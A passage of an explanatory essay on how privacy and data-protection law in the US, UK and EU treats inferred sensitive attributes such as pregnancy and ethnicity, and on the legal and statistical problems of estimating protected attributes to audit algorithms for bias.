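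California has since enforced the CCPA against a company that shared proxies without necessarily making the inference itself. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. The attorney general alleged that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, including articles for people newly diagnosed with a disease, which suggested that the reader had it. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require businesses to assess the risks before they process sensitive information or use software to infer someone's health from their presence at a sensitive place such as a clinic.

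Colorado would call the retailer's score a "sensitive data inference". Rules under the Colorado Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, use this term for inferences from personal data that a company uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. The rules give the example of location data, which is not necessarily sensitive but becomes so if a company uses it to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. Since 2025 Colorado has also classed precise location data as sensitive even when a company infers nothing from it.

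A company needs consent for such inferences, with a narrow exception for those about adults and teenagers. It can make these without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, it deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours, and it does not share them or use them for anything else. The pregnancy score would fail the first condition, because a reasonable consumer buying lotion would not expect the shop to predict a birth. It would probably also fail the second, since a retailer wants to keep the score for months.

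The UK's Article 9 is almost identical to the EU's. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on this article gives the example of surnames such as Singh and Hussain, which many people associate with an ethnicity or religion. A shop does not process special category data merely by keeping these names in its customer list, but it does if it selects them because of what they indicate, for instance to advertise products aimed at a religious group. The CJEU rejected this test of purpose in *OT*, but British courts do not have to follow that judgment because it came after Brexit, so the UK can keep the test.

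The ICO applied the test in 2022, when it fined Easylife, a catalogue company, £1.35 million for guessing the medical conditions of 145,400 customers from their purchases. If somebody bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, for example, Easylife assumed they had arthritis and phoned to sell them joint patches. Plenty of people without arthritis buy jar openers, but the weakness of the proxy did not help Easylife, because it had used the purchases to target people by health. The ICO later settled the company's appeal and reduced the fine to £250,000.

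The classification has mattered more in the UK since February 2026, when most of the data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Companies can now make significant decisions about people entirely by computer more freely, but the strict limits remain for decisions based on special category data. A lender that uses surnames or purchases therefore has a new reason to deny that it infers anything sensitive from them.

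Applied to the same pregnancy score, the four sets of rules differ mainly in whether the retailer has to ask first:

| Place | What brings the score under the rules | What the retailer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Processing purchases to link the customer to a pregnancy | Get consent before calculating it |
| California | Using the inference in a profile | Disclose it on request and let the customer limit its use |
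| Colorado | Using the inference to indicate a health condition | Get consent, with a narrow exception |
| UK | Using purchases because they indicate a health condition | Get explicit consent or meet another Article 9 condition |

None of the four rules requires the score to be accurate, but all leave some doubt about whether they cover a retailer that shows pram adverts without predicting a pregnancy.

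### The federal order on location data

The US has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. In January 2025 it finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, which sold mobile phone location data, and its subsidiary Venntel. The FTC alleged that Gravy had sold clients inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, based on where their phones had been. It challenged the sale of these inferences separately from the sale of the location data itself. The order bans the companies from selling or using data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, except in limited national security and law enforcement cases. They must also delete their historical location data and any products they made from it.

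Other FTC cases more closely resemble the retailer example. WilmerHale notes that Washington's attorney general cited an action over tracking particular groups, including pregnant women and union organisers.

The FTC probably would not bring the same charge today. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the case against Gravy for selling precise locations without proper consent, but dissented from the part about inferences. He argued that the FTC Act does not restrict what a company concludes from data it has obtained lawfully. On his view, the Act would not stop a retailer from calculating pregnancy scores from its own lawfully recorded sales. Ferguson became chairman less than a week after the order became final.

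### Whether sensitive categories still work

All these rules except the FTC's rely on lists of sensitive categories. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2023), Daniel Solove argues that such lists are unworkable because ordinary data can so easily stand in for sensitive data. A law that covers only explicit statements such as "pregnant" misses the retailer's score. If the law also covers everything from which someone could infer a pregnancy, it includes nearly all personal data, and the category no longer distinguishes sensitive data from the rest. Solove would have the law regulate how companies use data and the harm or risk this creates, regardless of the type of data.

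His approach deals well with the retailer that never calculates a score. A pram advert creates the same risk whether the software predicted a pregnancy or a nappy purchase, so the same rule would apply in both cases. His approach would also treat sending a coupon differently from a far more dangerous use, such as selling employers a list of women who are probably pregnant, whereas a category-based rule would count both as uses of health data.

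Harm is hard to foresee when a company collects the data. A retailer that scored its customers for likely pregnancy in 2021 might reasonably have thought the worst outcome was embarrassment. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and several states banned it. A record showing that a woman was probably pregnant in March and no longer buying for a baby in May could then become evidence against whoever had helped her. A rule that requires consent before scoring applies whether or not anyone foresaw this harm. Rules based on categories of data also tell a business in advance what it must not do, whereas a risk-based standard lets the company make the first assessment, even though it has a financial interest in finding the risk low.

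Engelmann and Nissenbaum use "privacy nihilism" to describe the view that categories of data should be abandoned because AI can supposedly infer everything from everything, and they count Solove's article as an example. They dispute that premise about AI. They also point out that lawmakers kept such categories through earlier alarms over computerised government files in the 1970s and 80s and digital surveillance in the 2000s, though this does not show that the categories worked. Their objection to the premise is sound, since many attributes reveal little about each other.

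The retailer's customer can take little comfort from this point, however, because her shopping list can reveal that she is pregnant. People buy certain products because they are pregnant, and the retailer can check a few months later whether its inference was right.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also reject a law based only on types of data. They favour contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on who sends and receives it and for what purpose, as well as on its type. A customer who tells a pharmacist she is pregnant expects the pharmacist to use this to recommend a safe medicine. If a supermarket passed the same fact to an insurer, it would break the expectations under which she bought the lotion. Under the theory, that flow is clearly inappropriate, but it is unclear whether the supermarket itself may send her a coupon, because shoppers expect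 shops to study what they buy and disagree about how far that should go.

### Duties attached to the inference

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

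The reliability requirement would address a weakness that none of the four sets of rules covers. Few of the retailer's customers are pregnant at any one time, so even a good score could be wrong about most of the people it flags, as in the earlier X-ray example. An employer who bought the list could not tell which people had been wrongly flagged.

The proposal does less about the retailer's own coupons. Sending a coupon is hardly an important decision, so the right might not apply. Even if it did, the woman who minds most is often one whose score is correct, and a better model would only strengthen the retailer's case that its predictions are reliable. She would have to argue that buying lotion and zinc is not an acceptable basis for predicting a pregnancy, which is a moral question that statistics cannot settle. The right to challenge has another drawback, because a customer has to tell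 the retailer whether she is pregnant in order to correct a false prediction.

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), a more recent proposal, concerns laws that protect a fact only if it comes from a particular source. An employer might receive a score that classifies an applicant as emotionally unstable. A law on neural data may apply if a wearable device produced the score from brain signals, but it may not apply if software produced the same score for the same employer from the applicant's old posts. California's definition of neural data, for example, expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources.

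Horiuchi's trigger applies, regardless of the source, when technology produces a score or label, somebody treats it as evidence of a person's mental state, and it is linked to an identifiable person. The label does not have to be true. Duties build up in stages as a company designs the system, generates the label and uses it. Brain signals can still bring extra duties if, for example, collecting them is invasive.

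The proposal covers only mental states, so a pregnancy score would need a similar source-neutral rule for health. That rule would give a pregnancy label the same basic status whether it came from a phone's location, purchases or a period-tracking app. This would remove an oddity in Washington's Act, which protects a visit to a maternity clinic automatically but protects purchases only once the business has drawn the inference. The retailer would also have duties while building the model, before it had scored anybody.

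The rule might also cover some retailers that avoid the word "pregnant". Under Horiuchi's test, a score renamed "engagement" or "propensity" still counts if its documented or actual function gives it the protected meaning. The rule would therefore apply if the marketing department used the nappy prediction to pick out expectant mothers. But a variable does not qualify merely because it correlates with the protected characteristic, so the rule would not cover software that only predicts the next purchase if nobody at the company reads its predictions as a sign of pregnancy.

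A rule on inferences therefore protects customers better against a retailer that wants to know who is pregnant, because it applies before any harm occurs and does not require customers to prove harm. It cannot govern a model that uses the same purchases without anyone inferring pregnancy. Solove's focus on use and harm suits that model better. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring consent for a pregnancy score and prohibiting particular uses of purchase data, such as charging expectant parents more, whether or not a score exists.

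## Inferring protected attributes to test for bias

A lender that has deleted its applicants' ethnicity from its records, or never asked for it, must collect or estimate it before it can compare approval rates across ethnic groups and check its model for bias. In the EU, an estimate may itself be special category data, so the lender may need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to test whether it is breaking discrimination law.

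### The exception in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 offered such an exception in Article 10(5). It was for "providers", meaning developers, of high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. They could process special category data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
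- The developer limited re-use of the data by technical means and used state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people had access, and the developer documented it.
- No other party received the data or had access to them.
- The developer deleted the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever came first.
- Its records explained why it needed these data and why others would not do.

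Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The six conditions stayed the same, but many more organisations can now rely on them:

| Organisation | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
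| Organisation using a high-risk system | No | Yes |
| Developer or user of any other AI system or model | No | Yes |

A bank that buys its credit model from another company can therefore test the model on its own applicants. The organisations in the last two rows may use the exception only for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation's preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest", one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows laws to make exceptions to Article 9.

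According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applies. Developers' duty to check high-risk systems for bias starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Until then, developers may test for bias but do not have to. For everyone else, Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to test.

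This regulation is the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, as Rijo explains. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that sensitive data continue to be used in bias testing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" requirement for every organisation in the table.

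The exception covers only AI, and the AI Act's definition leaves out software that merely carries out rules written by people. DUO's points score and the manual selection that caused most of the disparity would probably both have fallen outside the exception. An organisation does not need the exception to test for bias by sex or age, because neither is on the Article 9 list.

### Whether an estimate needs the exception

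Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that a company cannot avoid these problems by estimating people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses instead of asking them. Such an estimate is personal data under *Nowak*, and it is sensitive because it describes ethnicity, even if it is wrong.

The surnames and addresses probably become sensitive too. Some scholars would narrow Article 9 to cases where a company intends to draw the inference, or could draw it easily. Bias testing meets both criteria, since the tester intends to estimate the attribute and can do so with free software. Only a third proposed criterion, reliability, might exclude some tests, because estimates of ethnicity are often poor for small groups. Papageorgiou also notes that the link to a person is disputable if the method produces only a group figure,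 such as the percentage of women in a data set.

In *Misinterpretation, privacy and data protection challenges*, evidence submitted to a UK government advisory body, Rocher (2022) of the Oxford Internet Institute warned that inferring undisclosed information does not automatically protect privacy better than collecting it. Rocher cited the UK regulator's guidance that an inference made with reasonable certainty is likely to be special category data. Proxy data may therefore need similar protection and transparency to the real data.

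Rocher also did not expect technology to remove the problem. In 2016, for example, journalists identified politicians in a supposedly anonymous data set of three million Germans' browsing histories. Rocher also pointed out that a method can be accurate on average and still fail for everyone in a minority. Guessing gender from first names may be right for 98% of the UK population but wrong for every non-binary person.

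### Whether estimating is necessary

If the estimate is sensitive, the company must show that making it is strictly necessary. Papageorgiou divides this requirement into three comparisons between estimating an attribute and asking people for it.

Estimating ethnicity is more *intrusive* than collecting it in some ways and less in others. It uses more data, because the company processes a surname and an address to produce one ethnicity, and it takes away people's control over how others classify them. But a stored list of people's true ethnicity is easier to abuse, because a thief can use it at once without having to work out ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Papageorgiou gives the risk of abuse more weight, since Article 9 exists largely to prevent discrimination. Estimating loses this advantage if the company saves its estimates next to the names.

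Asking people for their protected attributes is usually more *effective* than inferring them, because true answers give more accurate results. Inference can work better when the bias depends on what someone else perceives. If a landlord rejects applicants with foreign-sounding names, an estimate based on names may describe the cause better than the applicants' own answers.

*Reasonableness* favours estimating, because the company already has the surnames and asking everyone would be slow and expensive. But Papageorgiou suggests that inferring sexual orientation from faces could be unreasonable on ethical grounds, however convenient it was.

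She reaches no general verdict, and the outcome is harder to predict because of the word "strictly", which could mean that a company may use sensitive data only if it has no other way to test for bias. Whatever "strictly" means, the second comparison depends on evidence, because an estimate that gives the wrong answer about discrimination can hardly be necessary for detecting it.

### How errors hide or exaggerate a gap

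US regulators have used estimated race to test for discrimination for years. They used it in a 2013 case in which they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing of car loans. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar tests. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) ran such a test on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, to see how far it can go wrong.

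They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. Everything else was fixed, including the car, credit and driving record. They then estimated each voter's race with a version of BISG that adds first names and uses ZIP codes, and assigned everyone to the most probable group. About 81% of the labels were right. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

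| Group | Reported race | Effect of wrong labels alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced every voter's premium with the average for their true race, so that only mislabelling could change the gap. Of the voters labelled Black, 22% were white, so the average for this label was $2.08 above the true white average. Of those labelled white, 11% were Black and 3% belonged to other minorities, so the average for that label was $0.37 above the true white average. This left a gap of $1.71 between the two labels. Mislabelling therefore reduced the measured gap by more than a third, because it mixes the groups, as randomised response also does.

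With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was larger than the true gap, probably because both the race estimate and the premium depend on where people live. BISG tends to label a Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code as white, so the people it labels Black live disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods, where premiums are higher. Xin and colleagues found that the errors followed the racial make-up of ZIP codes, and that the remaining errors were still correlated with premiums.

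A simplified example shows how this can make a gap appear where none exists. Groups A and B have 100 drivers each. 80 members of A and 20 of B live in the north, and the other 20 members of A and 80 of B live in the south. Southern premiums are $10 higher, but members of B have better driving records and pay $6 less than their neighbours in A. The two groups therefore pay the same on average, but an auditor who labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B will find that "B" pays $6.40 more.

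Auditors normally adjust for legitimate differences before they compare groups. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race. Using estimated race therefore overstated the gap by nearly a third. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two results differed by at most six cents.

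The study probably overstates how common the exaggeration is, because its premiums vary only by place, age and sex. If a decision has little to do with neighbourhood, the mixing of groups should be the larger error, and the audit should understate the gap. Earlier research on loans found both overstated and understated gaps. An auditor with only estimated race often cannot tell which error is larger, so Xin and colleagues recommend using such tests for diagnosis, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to methods that give a range of possible gaps instead of a single figure.

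### Equal results for estimated groups

A company that finds a gap may want to close it using the same estimates. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove that making decisions independent of the estimated attribute does not make them independent of the true one. They call the result folklore because researchers have long assumed it, but they found no published proof.

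Their counterexample works as a head count. Take 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The software labels 80 members of A correctly and labels the other 20 as B, along with all 100 members of B. The lender then accepts exactly half of the people with each label:

| Label | True group | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80 | 40 |
| B | A | 20 | 20 |
| B | B | 100 | 40 |

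The lender accepted 50% of the applicants under each label, but those accepted included 60 of the 100 true members of A and only 40 of the 100 members of B. The 20 mislabelled applicants had the highest scores among those labelled B, so they took places that the lender thought it was giving to group B.

A model that is fair when given people's true groups may become unfair when the company gives it estimates instead. Generali Lince and colleagues propose using the probability that each person belongs to a group rather than assigning everyone to one. In a test on synthetic data, this closed the gap between the two groups' predictions, while substituting a label left it in place. Their method still needs some people's true attributes for training.

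### Weak proxies

Estimating protected attributes more accurately is the obvious remedy, but it reveals more about each person. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) instead propose using inaccurate estimates on purpose, working out how inaccurate they are, and correcting the group totals for the error.

The method needs three estimates for each person. Suppose two groups are equally large and each estimate is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three will then agree for

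0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37

or 37% of people. If each were right 90% of the time, they would agree for 73%. The auditor can therefore calculate the accuracy from the rate of agreement, without knowing anyone's true group. At 70% accuracy, wrong labels shrink a gap to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its true size, as long as the errors are unrelated to the decision. An auditor who measures a gap of 8 percentage points can conclude that the real one is 20.

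Zhu and colleagues tested the full method on the COMPAS data, using three publicly available programs that guess race from names. The programs were right 68.85% of the time on average. The true gap between Black and other defendants was about 0.2, depending on the model. Using the programs' guesses directly gave an error of 41–51% of the true gap. The better of two versions of the correction reduced this error to 11–31%.

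A second test measured whether a model detects smiles equally often in photographs of men and women. It used a program that recognised sex with about 93% accuracy, but with 40% of the program's answers reversed at random, which cut its accuracy to 58.45%. This is randomised response with ε = 0.41. The uncorrected estimate of the gap was wrong by 78%, and the two versions of the correction were wrong by 9% and 20%. With less noise, at 82% accuracy, one version was worse than no correction: the uncorrected estimate was wrong by 7%, and the corrected ones by 5% and 21%.

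These are good results for such weak estimates, but the photographs were an easy test. The researchers added the noise themselves and simulated two of the three estimates, so the errors were close to independent by design. Errors in real estimates tend to be correlated. If a Black woman has a surname held mostly by white people, three programs that infer race from surnames will all tend to classify her as white, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The COMPAS programs all used names, which may partly explain why the remaining errors were larger there.

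As with any randomised response, the privacy guarantee does not cover the company's other data, which here include the photograph and the original 93% accurate guess. If Papageorgiou is right that accuracy is irrelevant, the weak label is also special category data. Weak proxies may still help a company satisfy Article 4a, which requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, and a thief would find less if the company deletes the accurate guesses.

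### Asking people or using data held elsewhere

A company can also avoid estimating altogether. The main options differ in who learns a person's ethnicity and in what can go wrong:

| Method | Who learns a person's ethnicity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate it from names and addresses | The company, as a guess | Errors follow neighbourhoods |
| Ask people to volunteer it | The company, for those who answer | Those who answer may be untypical |
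| Let a trusted third party hold it | The third party | Someone has to set up and fund that body |
| Request totals from a statistics office | Only the office, which already knows | Little detail on small groups |

The simplest way to collect protected attributes is to ask applicants to volunteer them, but asking after the decision can skew the results. Suppose a lender accepts 400 of 1,000 minority applicants and 600 of 1,000 others, then asks about ethnicity. If 60% of accepted applicants answer but only 20% of rejected ones do, the approval rates among those who answer are 67% and 82%. The gap appears to be 15 percentage points when it is 20. Asking before the decision avoids this error, though some applicants will fear that their answer will count against them. US law requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants about race but generally bars them from asking applicants for other loans.

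A trusted third party could hold people's ethnicity, match it to a company's decisions and return only the results. Xin and colleagues describe this as often more transparent and reliable than estimating ethnicity, citing work for the British government. In the EU, the fourth condition of Article 4a is an obstacle, because a lender that collects ethnicity under the exception may not give another party access to it. It is unclear whether "another party" includes a contractor that works only on the lender's instructions. The lender can more easily send its decisions to a body that already holds ethnicity data on its own legal basis.

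The study of Dutch students worked this way, and the national statistics office returned only rounded totals. Where such an office exists, this is the best way to detect a gap, since it uses real data and the company never sees them. It also makes estimating protected attributes harder to justify, because the first condition of Article 4a rules out using sensitive data if other data would do. But many countries have no register of ethnic origin. Totals are also less useful than individual records for working out how to retrain a model, and they need protection too, because if two totals cover the same people except for one man, the difference between them shows his origin.

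### The auditor's purpose

When none of these options is available, the choice is between estimating the protected attribute and not testing for bias. One argument for allowing estimates is that auditors and decision-makers use them differently. A lender that labels an applicant as a member of a minority may refuse the loan because of it. An auditor uses the label only to calculate an average, which doesn't change the decision on the loan. A wrong label can therefore lead a lender to refuse a loan, but it only makes an auditor's average slightly less accurate. Solove's proposal to regulate data according to harm would support this distinction.

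A rule based only on whether someone meant to infer a sensitive fact could be stricter with an auditor than with the lender under investigation. An auditor looks at surnames because they indicate ethnicity, and in the UK that purpose brings them under Article 9. A lender whose model rejects people by postcode may never have thought about ethnicity. In the EU, after *Meta*, good intentions do not take an auditor's estimates outside Article 9 either.

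The main objection to special treatment is that data inferred for a bias test can later be used for other purposes. A file of estimated ethnicities is as useful to a marketing department, a thief or a hostile government as it was to the auditor. Papageorgiou cites cases in which population records made it easier to persecute racial and religious groups. Her point about autonomy also applies, because the auditor has classified people without asking them, whatever happens to the file.

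Auditing is also harder to distinguish from decision-making once a company acts on what it finds. Meta estimates race to measure the skew in its housing adverts, then changes its bids to reduce the skew. Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it. A lender that raises the scores of people it believes to be in group B is using the estimate to decide about individuals, and a member of B mislabelled as A doesn't get the increase.

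The auditor's better argument therefore rests on restrictions that others can check, such as separate storage, a ban on re-use and prompt deletion. Article 4a takes this approach by treating the data as sensitive and permitting their use under conditions. This is safer than exempting anyone who claims to be looking for bias. It would be safer still if the rules were stricter for estimates that change somebody's result than for estimates that only go into a total.
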